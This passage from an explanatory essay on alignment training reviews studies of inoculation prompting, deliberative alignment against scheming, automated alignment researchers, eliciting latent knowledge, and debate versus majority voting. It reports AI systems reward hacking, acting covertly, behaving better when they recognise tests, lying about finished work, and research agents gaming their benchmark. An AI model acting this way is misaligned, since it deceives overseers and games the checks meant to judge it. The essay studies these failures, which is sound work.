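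Evidence on the main benefit also conflicts. In a replication of the Anthropic work with open models, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable gain from inoculation. Jose and Stastny found a gain only when the permission was present during reinforcement learning. They also tried to instil the idea beforehand by training a model on 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Its answers then favoured reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. After it learned to cheat, however, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's answers about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect its behaviour.

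Suppressing a model's bad habit also doesn't teach it the skill it lacks. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used problems about greatest common divisors to study models that agree with users' false claims. Inoculation rarely taught the models to reject the false claim and give the right answer. Similarly, a coding agent that stops special-casing the tests may still not know how to fix the coupon bug.

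## Training for intended behaviour in new situations

Better graders and gentler optimisation reduce what a system gains by cheating in training, but they don't determine what it will do on tasks that nobody grades. That depends on whether it has learned Christiano's intended policy or the instrumental one, and people can't tell which from the training score alone. Some developers teach a model general principles and reward it for applying them in varied situations, hoping it will also apply them in new ones. Others try to train a model to report what it knows, so that people learn of problems they would have missed.

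### Reasoning from written rules

Safety training often gives a model examples of good answers and leaves it to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches the model the rules themselves and trains it to reason from them before answering. The developers first put the rules in the prompt and have a model write reasoning that applies them. After filtering out poor examples, they train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the rules in the prompt, so it has to learn the rules. They then use reinforcement learning, with a grader that checks answers against the rules.

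Suppose the coding agent has corrected the coupon total but found that refunds now fail in a case no test covers. Training it on examples of reporting failed tests may not help, because no test has failed. A rule against withholding relevant information covers the refund failure, but it helps only if the agent applies it.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried the method against scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they wrote a short set of rules against covert action and trained versions of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from these rules. They defined covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for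 o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

These figures come from 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built separately from the training tasks, so the models could not have simply memorised the right behaviour for each test. Rare but serious failures remained, and improvement was smaller in an evaluation based on realistic ChatGPT conversations. In that evaluation, deception, such as claiming to have improved a user's code without doing so, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%.

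One possible reason for the difference is that the models often recognised the covert-action tests as tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added such thoughts. The training had also made the models more likely to notice that they were being evaluated.

An invented example shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If training only raised the share of tests it recognised from 20% to 80%, its measured rate would fall from 8.2% to 2.8%, while real users would see no change. Recognition alone could not bring the rate below 1%, so a thirtyfold drop would mean that the model's behaviour had also changed, though perhaps only in situations it took to be tests.

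OpenAI found that ordinary reinforcement learning to improve models' abilities also makes them more aware of being evaluated, so the problem is likely to grow even where developers never train against scheming. The researchers could study it only because they could read the models' reasoning, which is another reason not to penalise what models write there.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

In emergent misalignment, bad behaviour learned in one subject can spread to others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations about difficult situations in 12 domains, including law, education and health. Each conversation targeted one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction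 or caution about irreversible harm, and came with criteria for rewarding a good response. A control model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computation, but only on the standard data.

The trait-trained model did better than the control on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. The model also solved more problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering (30.5% against 23.4%), so better behaviour did not come with worse coding.

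Further runs tested transfer between subjects more strictly. A model whose trait data left out health and science still improved on health evaluations. Another, whose trait data covered only health, beat the control on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects. One of these measured cheating on impossible coding tasks, and the score rose from 0.14 to 0.40 (higher is better). It is surprising that training on medical conversations reduced cheating on code, though a score of 0.40 suggests that plenty of cheating remained.

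The reward seems to have produced these gains, because training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations. Refusals explain only part of the effect. The trait-trained model refused more often, on the alignment evaluations (23.9% against 13.2%) and in everyday chats (2.7% against 1.5%). But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

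They also checked whether the model behaved well only on tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used material from real use of OpenAI's products, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 for the whole set. Deliberative alignment also produced a smaller improvement on realistic material. The 16 evaluations differ from the rest in other ways too, but the smaller figure is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

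The researchers tested the models under pressure by adding instructions to play a harmful or helpful role. The table gives average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations.

| Role in the prompt | Control | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives disallowed mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

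Both harmful roles did much less damage to the trait-trained model than to the other model. The helpful role improved both models about equally, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

In a harsher test, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice. The trait-trained model's scores on three broader alignment evaluations fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through any reinforcement learning. The protection may therefore have come from reinforcement learning in general. The study's error bars also cover only variation between test samples, so it is unclear how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

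### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents might take over the search for data and rewards that improve behaviour widely. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this with agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, each measured by three to five benchmarks.

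Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any scores, and then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

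The score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed, as a percentage. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that scored 80%, 80% and 5% on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only about 32%, so fixing only the easy benchmarks was not enough for a high score.

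The agents found improvements for all ten failures. Their top-ranked methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also worked in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out misbehaviour. Using varied benchmarks was important because optimising only one did not produce improvements that generalised.

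For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, taking up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The size of the lead depends heavily on whether the comparison is with the average human idea or the best one. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%, but the human figure is an average over all their ideas. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea.

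The people also had no chance to test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, which a second attempt might have fixed. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct contest between people and AI. It is better evidence that cheap, repeated trial and error, at about $4 an hour per agent, is valuable when a benchmark can separate good methods from bad ones.

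In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, a set of around 2,400 examples brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been directly optimising this score, which came from Petri, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's training.

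A monitor confirmed that the automated researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which Chen and colleagues excluded. In most of them, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some agents disguised training data that imitated the benchmarks.

### Failures without a good benchmark

All of this depended on benchmarks. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or very rare. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each trial slow and expensive. For some tasks, people could not write a reliable benchmark at all. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding whether a body of test results shows that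 a new model is safe.

If agents learn such tasks from human approval, their remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Reviewers may also combine individually correct results wrongly. Suppose each of three safety tests passes a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the tests err independently, the model has a one in a thousand chance of passing all three. If they always err together, for example because the model recognises them as tests, the chance is one in ten. Reviewers who assumed independence would then understate the risk a hundredfold.

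Scientists usually correct such mistakes when later experiments or products fail. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone found the error. Their argument concerns systems far more capable than people. It applies less strongly to a shop's coding agent, because customers will eventually report its mistakes with refunds.

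An earlier experiment on weak-to-strong training suggests that a good benchmark result may not last. Anthropic reports that automated researchers closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full performance, while two people closed 23%. According to a headline in The Decoder, the results then vanished in production.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

People could judge more of a system's work if it told them what it knew. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem of getting a system to do this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security camera would show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Footage from a camera that somebody has tampered with might look just as good. To predict that footage accurately, the AI must represent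 the tampering in some way, so the developers train an extra component, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

The reporter could translate what the AI knows (the intended policy) or predict what a person watching the footage would believe (the instrumental policy). Christiano and colleagues call these the direct translator and the human simulator.

Better data can help separate the two. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and label what really happened. A reporter that simulated the observers would get some of these cases wrong. One that simulated a person who considered every trick known to people would get them right, but would still miss tampering that no person understands.

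Other proposals penalise the reporter for how it works internally. A human simulator has to contain something like a model of people, so developers could train a second network to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and penalise the reporter if the second network succeeded. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews 197 proposals submitted to a contest, gives a counterexample. The reporter could be a scrambled human simulator, which gives the same answers as before but whose internal activity doesn't help the second network make its predictions.

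Training might select a scrambled simulator if it selects whichever reporter has the lowest total of complexity and penalties. As an invented example, let direct translation have a complexity of 100 and human simulation a complexity of 10, with a penalty of 1,000 for a simulator that the second network can exploit. If scrambling adds 20, the scrambled simulator has a total of 30 and avoids the penalty, so training would still select it over the direct translator, however large the penalty.

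Direct translation could be this hard if the AI represented the world very differently from people, for instance as individual atoms. Nobody has shown that a real network would learn a scrambled simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, because they want one that works however capable AI becomes. A penalty that fails this standard might still help with current models.

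### Having people judge a learned explanation

Imitative generalisation tries to replace the network's way of extending its training to new cases with a human one. Developers search for an explanation that people find plausible and that helps them predict known results. People then use the explanation to label new cases, and a model learns to imitate their labels. In a simple version, the search looks for the explanation z that maximises

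$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

where P_H(z) is how plausible people find the explanation before seeing the data. The sum measures how well they could predict each known result y from its case x if they accepted the explanation. Nobody could read all the data, so models that have learned to predict people's judgements do most of this work.

Suppose the data are past changes to the shop's code, some of which broke refunds. One explanation is that refunds break when a change alters the stored price but not the refund calculation, and another is that they break when the programmer's name begins with M. If people give the sensible explanation a probability of one in a hundred and the silly one a probability of one in a million, the sensible one's log probability is higher by ln 10,000, or about 9.2. The sensible explanation would therefore still score higher overall if the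 silly one fit the data better by 5 units of log probability. A network trained only to fit the data might well learn the silly one.

The method works only if people can understand the best explanation. Christiano and colleagues point out that it may contain no familiar concepts. In the vault example, it might describe physical processes so unlike everyday objects that people could follow it step by step, correctly predict every frame of the footage, and still not know where the diamond was. Limiting the search to explanations in everyday terms would avoid this problem but leave out whatever the AI knows that those terms can't express.

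### What small experiments have found

Experiments suggest that models hold information that contradicts their answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studied models that answered truthfully when the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt. To a significant extent, the probes could still identify the right answers to hard questions with Bob in the prompt, which the models answered falsely.

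This result is encouraging for the direct translator because the models still contained the correct answers, and easy questions were enough to locate them. But the researchers had trained the models to give false answers in response to a name. A model that learned by itself to simulate its reviewers might store its knowledge in a form that is harder to read.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to change a model's answers by telling it during training how reliable its evaluator is, then telling it after training that the evaluator is ideal. They tested this on a small model that had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. The prompt stated how easily the evaluator was swayed. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how easily the evaluator was swayed.

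After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator could not be swayed at all. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Descriptions assigned at random gave no benefit. However, three of the nine training runs with correct descriptions failed to overcome the model's habit of agreeing.

The task was also easier than the problem that motivated it. Training already rewarded the model for rejecting wrong answers whenever accepting one earned less than 1 point, so the model only had to extend behaviour it had practised. The developers also knew exactly how unreliable the evaluator was, which they usually wouldn't know about a human reviewer who misses refund faults.

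In a second test, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles and then asked it for unbiased ones. The model's answers scored 82.0% for even-handedness before this training and 49.8% after it. When the training included descriptions of the slant, the score was 64.8%, so the descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop.

### Whether good data is enough

Optimists expect ordinary training with good data to usually produce the intended policy, because honesty is simpler to learn. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and a language model already has concepts such as honesty from its early training. In weak-to-strong experiments, strong models also avoided some of their weaker teachers' errors. They did so more reliably after training on unlabelled material related to the task, which presumably made the relevant concepts clearer. The strongest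 evidence for the optimists is the model that learned good conduct from health conversations and then cheated less at coding.

Sceptics reply that bad rules, such as "agree with the user", can be simple too, and sycophancy has persisted through extensive ordinary training. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 lied in 29% of samples about having completed the work. Newer models may do better, but these two had been through their developers' full training.

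Good behaviour also doesn't seem to be a single quality that training can increase. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on many alignment evaluations, the average correlation between evaluations was only about 0.11. That was more than chance would produce, and the strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation. The evaluations therefore share something that training could improve, but a model that does well on most of them may still do badly on the next.

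The two sides differ most over questions that nobody can check. An optimist can treat these as one more unfamiliar subject. Christiano treats them as a special case, because they are the only questions on which the intended and instrumental policies give different answers. The spread of good behaviour from health to coding doesn't settle this, because in all of these experiments somebody could tell good answers from bad, even on subjects the model had never trained on. A shop owner therefore has decent grounds to expect that such training will make an agent behave better on unfamiliar code, but much weaker grounds to trust the agent's assurance that no hidden fault remains.

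## The baseline to beat: drawing many answers and combining them

Many methods for making a system's work more reliable use several times as much computation as a single answer. In a debate, for example, three copies of a model might each write three messages, for a total of nine outputs. If the debate beats a single answer, the improvement may come from the discussion or simply from producing more outputs. To tell which, researchers can compare the debate with the combined result of many separate answers from the same model, using the same amount of computation for both.

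### Majority voting

The usual way to combine short answers is a majority vote, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, called self-consistency. A model reasons through the same question n times, with some randomness, and the method returns the most common final answer:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

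Here a_i is the answer from attempt i, and each attempt adds 1 to the count for its own answer. The idea is that different correct lines of reasoning end at the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to end at different answers. Using 40 attempts per question raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems.

Voting requires answers that can match. Two fixes for a coupon bug rarely contain the same code, but a developer could run nine fixes on the same shopping baskets and group together those that charge the same totals.

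Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of nine independent attempts is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if at least five attempts are:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{\,9-k} \approx 0.73$$

If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 27%. Voting therefore makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. The table adds a third case, in which the model gets 80% of attempts right on two thirds of tasks and 20% on the rest, perhaps because it misinterprets what those users want.

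| Votes | 60% on every task | 40% on every task | 80% on two thirds of tasks, 20% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 67% |

### Shared errors

In the first and third cases, a single attempt is right 60% of the time on average. But in the third, no number of votes can raise accuracy above 67%, because adding votes makes a wrong answer more likely on the misunderstood tasks. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this result for two-way votes whose errors have shared causes. As the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which a single attempt is right less than half the time.

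Misunderstanding the user is this kind of error. Suppose a shop's owner wants customers to get only the larger of two discounts, so a $40 item should cost $30, but the agent combines the discounts and charges $27 in 90% of its attempts. A vote among nine attempts then gives $27 about 99.9% of the time. Asking the owner whether the discounts combine would help more than drawing a thousand more samples.

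A common way to express the loss is the effective number of votes. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, then N attempts have an effective size of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. With a correlation of ρ, no number of attempts is worth more than 1/ρ independent votes. In the table's third case, ρ is one third, so nine attempts are worth about 2.5 votes and an unlimited number are worth 3. The formula describes how steady the vote share is, which isn't quite the same as accuracy. If the model were right more than half the time on every task, a majority vote over enough attempts would still give the right answer despite the correlation.

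Making the votes more varied is hard. *Model Capability Dominates* examined an obvious approach, giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, in a mathematics competition for AI systems. This approach failed, and the ability of the underlying model mattered far more.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted.

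Longer reasoning may add to the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Agreement among a reasoning model's attempts is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that neither agreement in a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its next words could identify the hard science problems on which voting helps small models.

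### Best-of-n selection

When outputs can't be put to a vote, a developer can use best-of-n selection, keeping the output that a grader scores highest. This leaves the model unchanged but still optimises a proxy. Choosing the best of 16 outputs gives a KL divergence from the starting model of about 1.8, by the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n from the overoptimisation experiments. Suppose again that the coding agent takes a shortcut in 1% of attempts, and that a reward model scores shortcuts above all genuine work. Selection then picks a shortcut whenever the 16 attempts include one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%, so selection makes shortcuts about fifteen times as common.

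Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which much of the literature treats as exact, is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value when the model is very unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, but it can be far too high when there are few distinct outcomes. For example, with two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), however large n is.

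The same thing happens when many outputs share a score. Suppose the grader is a test suite that returns only pass or fail, 60% of attempts pass, and the developer picks at random among those. The divergence then can't exceed ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. Drawing more attempts only makes it more likely that at least one passes. It doesn't favour shortcuts over genuine fixes that also pass, whereas a reward model's finer scores might.

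Best-of-n is a hard baseline to beat. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which its outputs won more comparisons at a given KL divergence than those of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But it uses more compute per request. If a training run takes as much compute as generating 150 million outputs, best-of-16, which needs 15 extra outputs per request, will have used more compute in total after ten million requests. A fair comparison with a trained model therefore has to include the number of requests over which the training compute is spread.

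### Voting compared with discussion

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of discussion from that of extra answers. Five copies of a model answered each question, read one another's answers, and revised their own for up to five rounds before a final vote. Nobody assigned them sides, unlike in the debates designed for oversight. For comparison, the researchers also took a vote on the five initial answers. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

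| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate in which all agents read each other, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| The same debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate in which agents read only some others, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Vote on the five initial answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting did best on average with both models, even though it used only the five answers that each debate began with. With Qwen, however, voting's advantage came entirely from the two arithmetic and mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, two rounds of debate in which all agents read each other's answers averaged 70.3%, compared with 69.1% for voting.

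To explain the overall pattern, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers from agents with the same beliefs and adds each one to its counts. On average, three of the five are right, so its expected belief afterwards is

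$$\frac{6+3}{10+5} = 0.6$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In this model, some debates lead an agent towards the truth and others lead it away, and the two effects cancel out. In the experiments, the agents' average individual accuracy also barely changed from round to round.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that agents update by counting answers, without judging the reasons behind them. Agents that found correct arguments more convincing would improve on average, so the theorem can't rule out useful discussion. Choi and colleagues tested the best possible case by preventing agents from abandoning a right answer once they had given it. Qwen's average in five-round debates then rose from about 71% to 83%. Real systems can't do this, because they don't know which answer is right. When they used the majority's answer as a guide instead,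 debate reached at most 76.3%, just below plain voting.

### Matching the budget

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng ran a larger comparison in September 2026 (*Beyond Symmetric Agents*), with 23 open models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds. The baseline was a majority vote on nine independent answers, the same number of outputs as in the debate.

| Benchmark | Single answer | Debate | Vote on nine answers |
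|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points. Compared with a vote among nine answers, it had no advantage on the first two benchmarks and lost by a statistically significant 2.3 points on the third. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), mostly because the agents had to reread one another's answers. Teams of three different models showed the same pattern, losing by about 1 point to a vote among the same models.

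The discussions changed more answers from wrong to right (7.6%) than from right to wrong (4.0%), and nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. But independent samples achieved at least as much with less computation.

A technical fault at first made debate look worse than it was. Some debates grew too long for the models to process, so the agents returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points, but the gap fell to less than 0.1 after the researchers reran the affected cases with a higher limit on text length.

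Other studies used different controls to isolate the effect of discussion. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) had ten copies of a small model either debate, revise their own answers alone, or read reasoning about unrelated problems. Debate was no more accurate than revising alone and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Agents often adopted the most common answer among their peers, even when their own initial answer was right. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that discussion always lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

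Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE* (November 2026) audited nine published studies of systems in which several agents communicate. Five of the studies compared these systems with both a single answer and a pool of sampled answers. The communicating agents beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but the pool did at least as well as the agents in 53 of these. In only about 15 of those 53 had the agents' advantage over the single answer clearly exceeded random variation. Across all comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, the agents scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so this average doesn't describe the whole literature.

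Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a test that counted every token. Five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debated difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds, using about as many tokens as 22 separate answers. The debates were right 56.7% of the time, and a vote on 16 answers, which used fewer tokens, was right 58.1% of the time. The difference was within the margin of error, and the test ruled out an advantage for debate of more than about 3.5 points. There was a clearer difference in how often all five copies agreed on a wrong answer, which happened on 16.4% of questions after debate and 2.4% when they answered independently.

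A single long chain of reasoning is another way to use the same budget. One of the audited studies, by Tran and Kiela, gave single agents and groups the same number of thinking tokens. The groups were ahead in only 32 of 96 comparisons, though the average difference was just 0.7 points. Ferreira and colleagues found that voting over answers from long reasoning was the most effective option they tried. This fits with Althoubi's result, because reasoning can improve each attempt while making the remaining errors more alike.

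### Where discussion or weighting helped

Communication should help most when agents know different things. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, each of five agents saw shared clues that pointed to the wrong answer and only some of the clues that pointed to the right one. Debate was right 18.2% of the time, while a vote on 30 independent answers, which used nearly as much compute, was right 1% of the time. But both did worse than random guessing among the four options (25%), and one agent with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time. The debating agents mostly failed to share what they knew. A developer who can give one agent all the relevant files should therefore try that first.

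The agents' instructions also matter. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of different models on finding errors in other models' work. When the two had to argue opposite sides, they invented evidence and overstated their claims. When they had to reach agreement, they dropped useful objections. Pairs that were instead told to supply missing evidence, accept correct points and check quotations against the source beat both self-consistency and voting at the same token budget. Error detection is close to code review, so this is the most relevant positive result for the coding agent, though it depends on the models following an instruction to be truthful.

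Weighting votes unequally can also help. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, drew 128 answers per question from a small Qwen model and divided them into 16 groups. A group whose answers agreed kept most of its voting weight, and a divided group passed more of its weight to groups with similar reasoning. Accuracy on about 12,000 questions rose from 40.7% to 42.2%. At least one group had the right answer on 44.7% of questions, so the method achieved over a third of the largest gain possible from choosing among the groups' answers.

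Althoubi, however, found that weighting votes by confidence never beat plain majority voting in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, after correction for multiple comparisons. Sakai and colleagues had enough questions to detect a gain of 1.5 points, which a smaller test could miss, but they used one small model with unusually random outputs. Weighted voting looks like a modest refinement that needs testing on each new model.

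For decisions to approve or reject something, changing the number of votes needed for approval may help more. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied 174,384 such votes by 28 models. Setting this threshold according to how harmful each kind of mistake is, instead of always requiring a majority, lowered their measure of loss from 60.25 to 52.50, even when the calculation treated errors as independent. A shop that loses more from a faulty payment change than from a delayed one might require eight approvals out of nine.

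A developer could also use debate only for the questions that need it, if it could recognise them with little computation. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared single answers, a vote among three answers, and debate on questions that require several facts. Picking a method that got each question right, whenever there was one, would have scored about 14 points higher than using the best single method throughout. Using debate only when all three answers in the vote differed achieved at most 19% of the possible gain from choosing between voting and debate.

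Disagreement was a poor guide because debate often helped where the votes had agreed. With a Llama model, debate corrected a wrong vote on 47 questions, and on 17 of these all three votes had been the same. (The abstract puts the share of unanimous cases at 66%, but the paper's table gives 36%. In 66% of cases, at least two votes agreed.)

### What follows for alignment methods

A critic, a debate or a panel of reviewers that does no better than pooling answers has not justified its use on that task. Debate may still be useful for oversight, because the benchmarks measure accuracy on questions with known answers, and the models gain nothing by misleading anyone. Oversight requires a judge that continues to reward good work as a stronger system learns to obtain high scores. Pooling the judge's verdicts doesn't ensure this. Kenton and colleagues found that a judge that voted eight times on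 each solution was fooled less after training included a critic.

Pooling also can't replace training a better policy. If an agent aims to pass tests, all of its samples come from a policy with that aim, and choosing the one that passes the most tests makes the problem worse. Pooling can reveal some doubts about the user's intention, though. If six coupon fixes charge $27 and three charge $30, the developer has a good reason to ask the owner which amount is right before accepting the majority's answer. But nine fixes that all charge $27 could still share the same misunderstanding.

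### A recipe for a fair comparison

1. **Fix the budget before seeing results.** Count everything the models read and write, including messages they reread. A shared upper limit isn't enough. In the study by Hu and colleagues, debate and voting had the same limit, but a typical debate on the multi-fact questions generated over 400 tokens and a typical set of three votes fewer than 120.

2. **Give the baseline enough samples.** For a debate with K agents and T rounds, in which agents read only the previous round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates the number of separate answers that would use as many tokens as

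$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

   where r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. With three agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, the baseline should have 15 answers, not nine. Showing that a method helps requires a baseline with at least as large a budget. If a baseline with a smaller budget does as well, that is enough to reject the claim.

3. **Use controls that isolate the new part.** Both sides need the same models, tools and tests. Useful controls include one long chain of reasoning, agents that revise their answers alone, and agents that read irrelevant messages of the same length.

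4. **Report separately on tasks where most samples are wrong.** *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls it a rescue when a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, and a regression when it does the reverse. On 1,000 tasks, a method with 50 rescues and 10 regressions has the same net gain as one with 200 rescues and 160 regressions, but the second spoils 16 times as many answers that voting would have got right. Agreement among samples doesn't reliably identify the tasks where the majority is wrong, so the test set needs answers checked by some other means. For a coding agent, it should include requests that the agent usually misreads, with the correct behaviour confirmed by the people who made them.

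## Evidence that the intended objective was learned

A training method can outperform a vote among many answers on the same budget, but that result doesn't show what objective the system has learned. Christiano's intended and instrumental policies can earn the same scores, so a high average score isn't enough to tell them apart. Test results still provide some evidence, and the amount is easy to calculate.

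### What a clean record shows

Suppose developers run a coding agent on 10,000 tasks and it never cheats. If its true cheating rate is p and the tasks are independent trials, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^10,000. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

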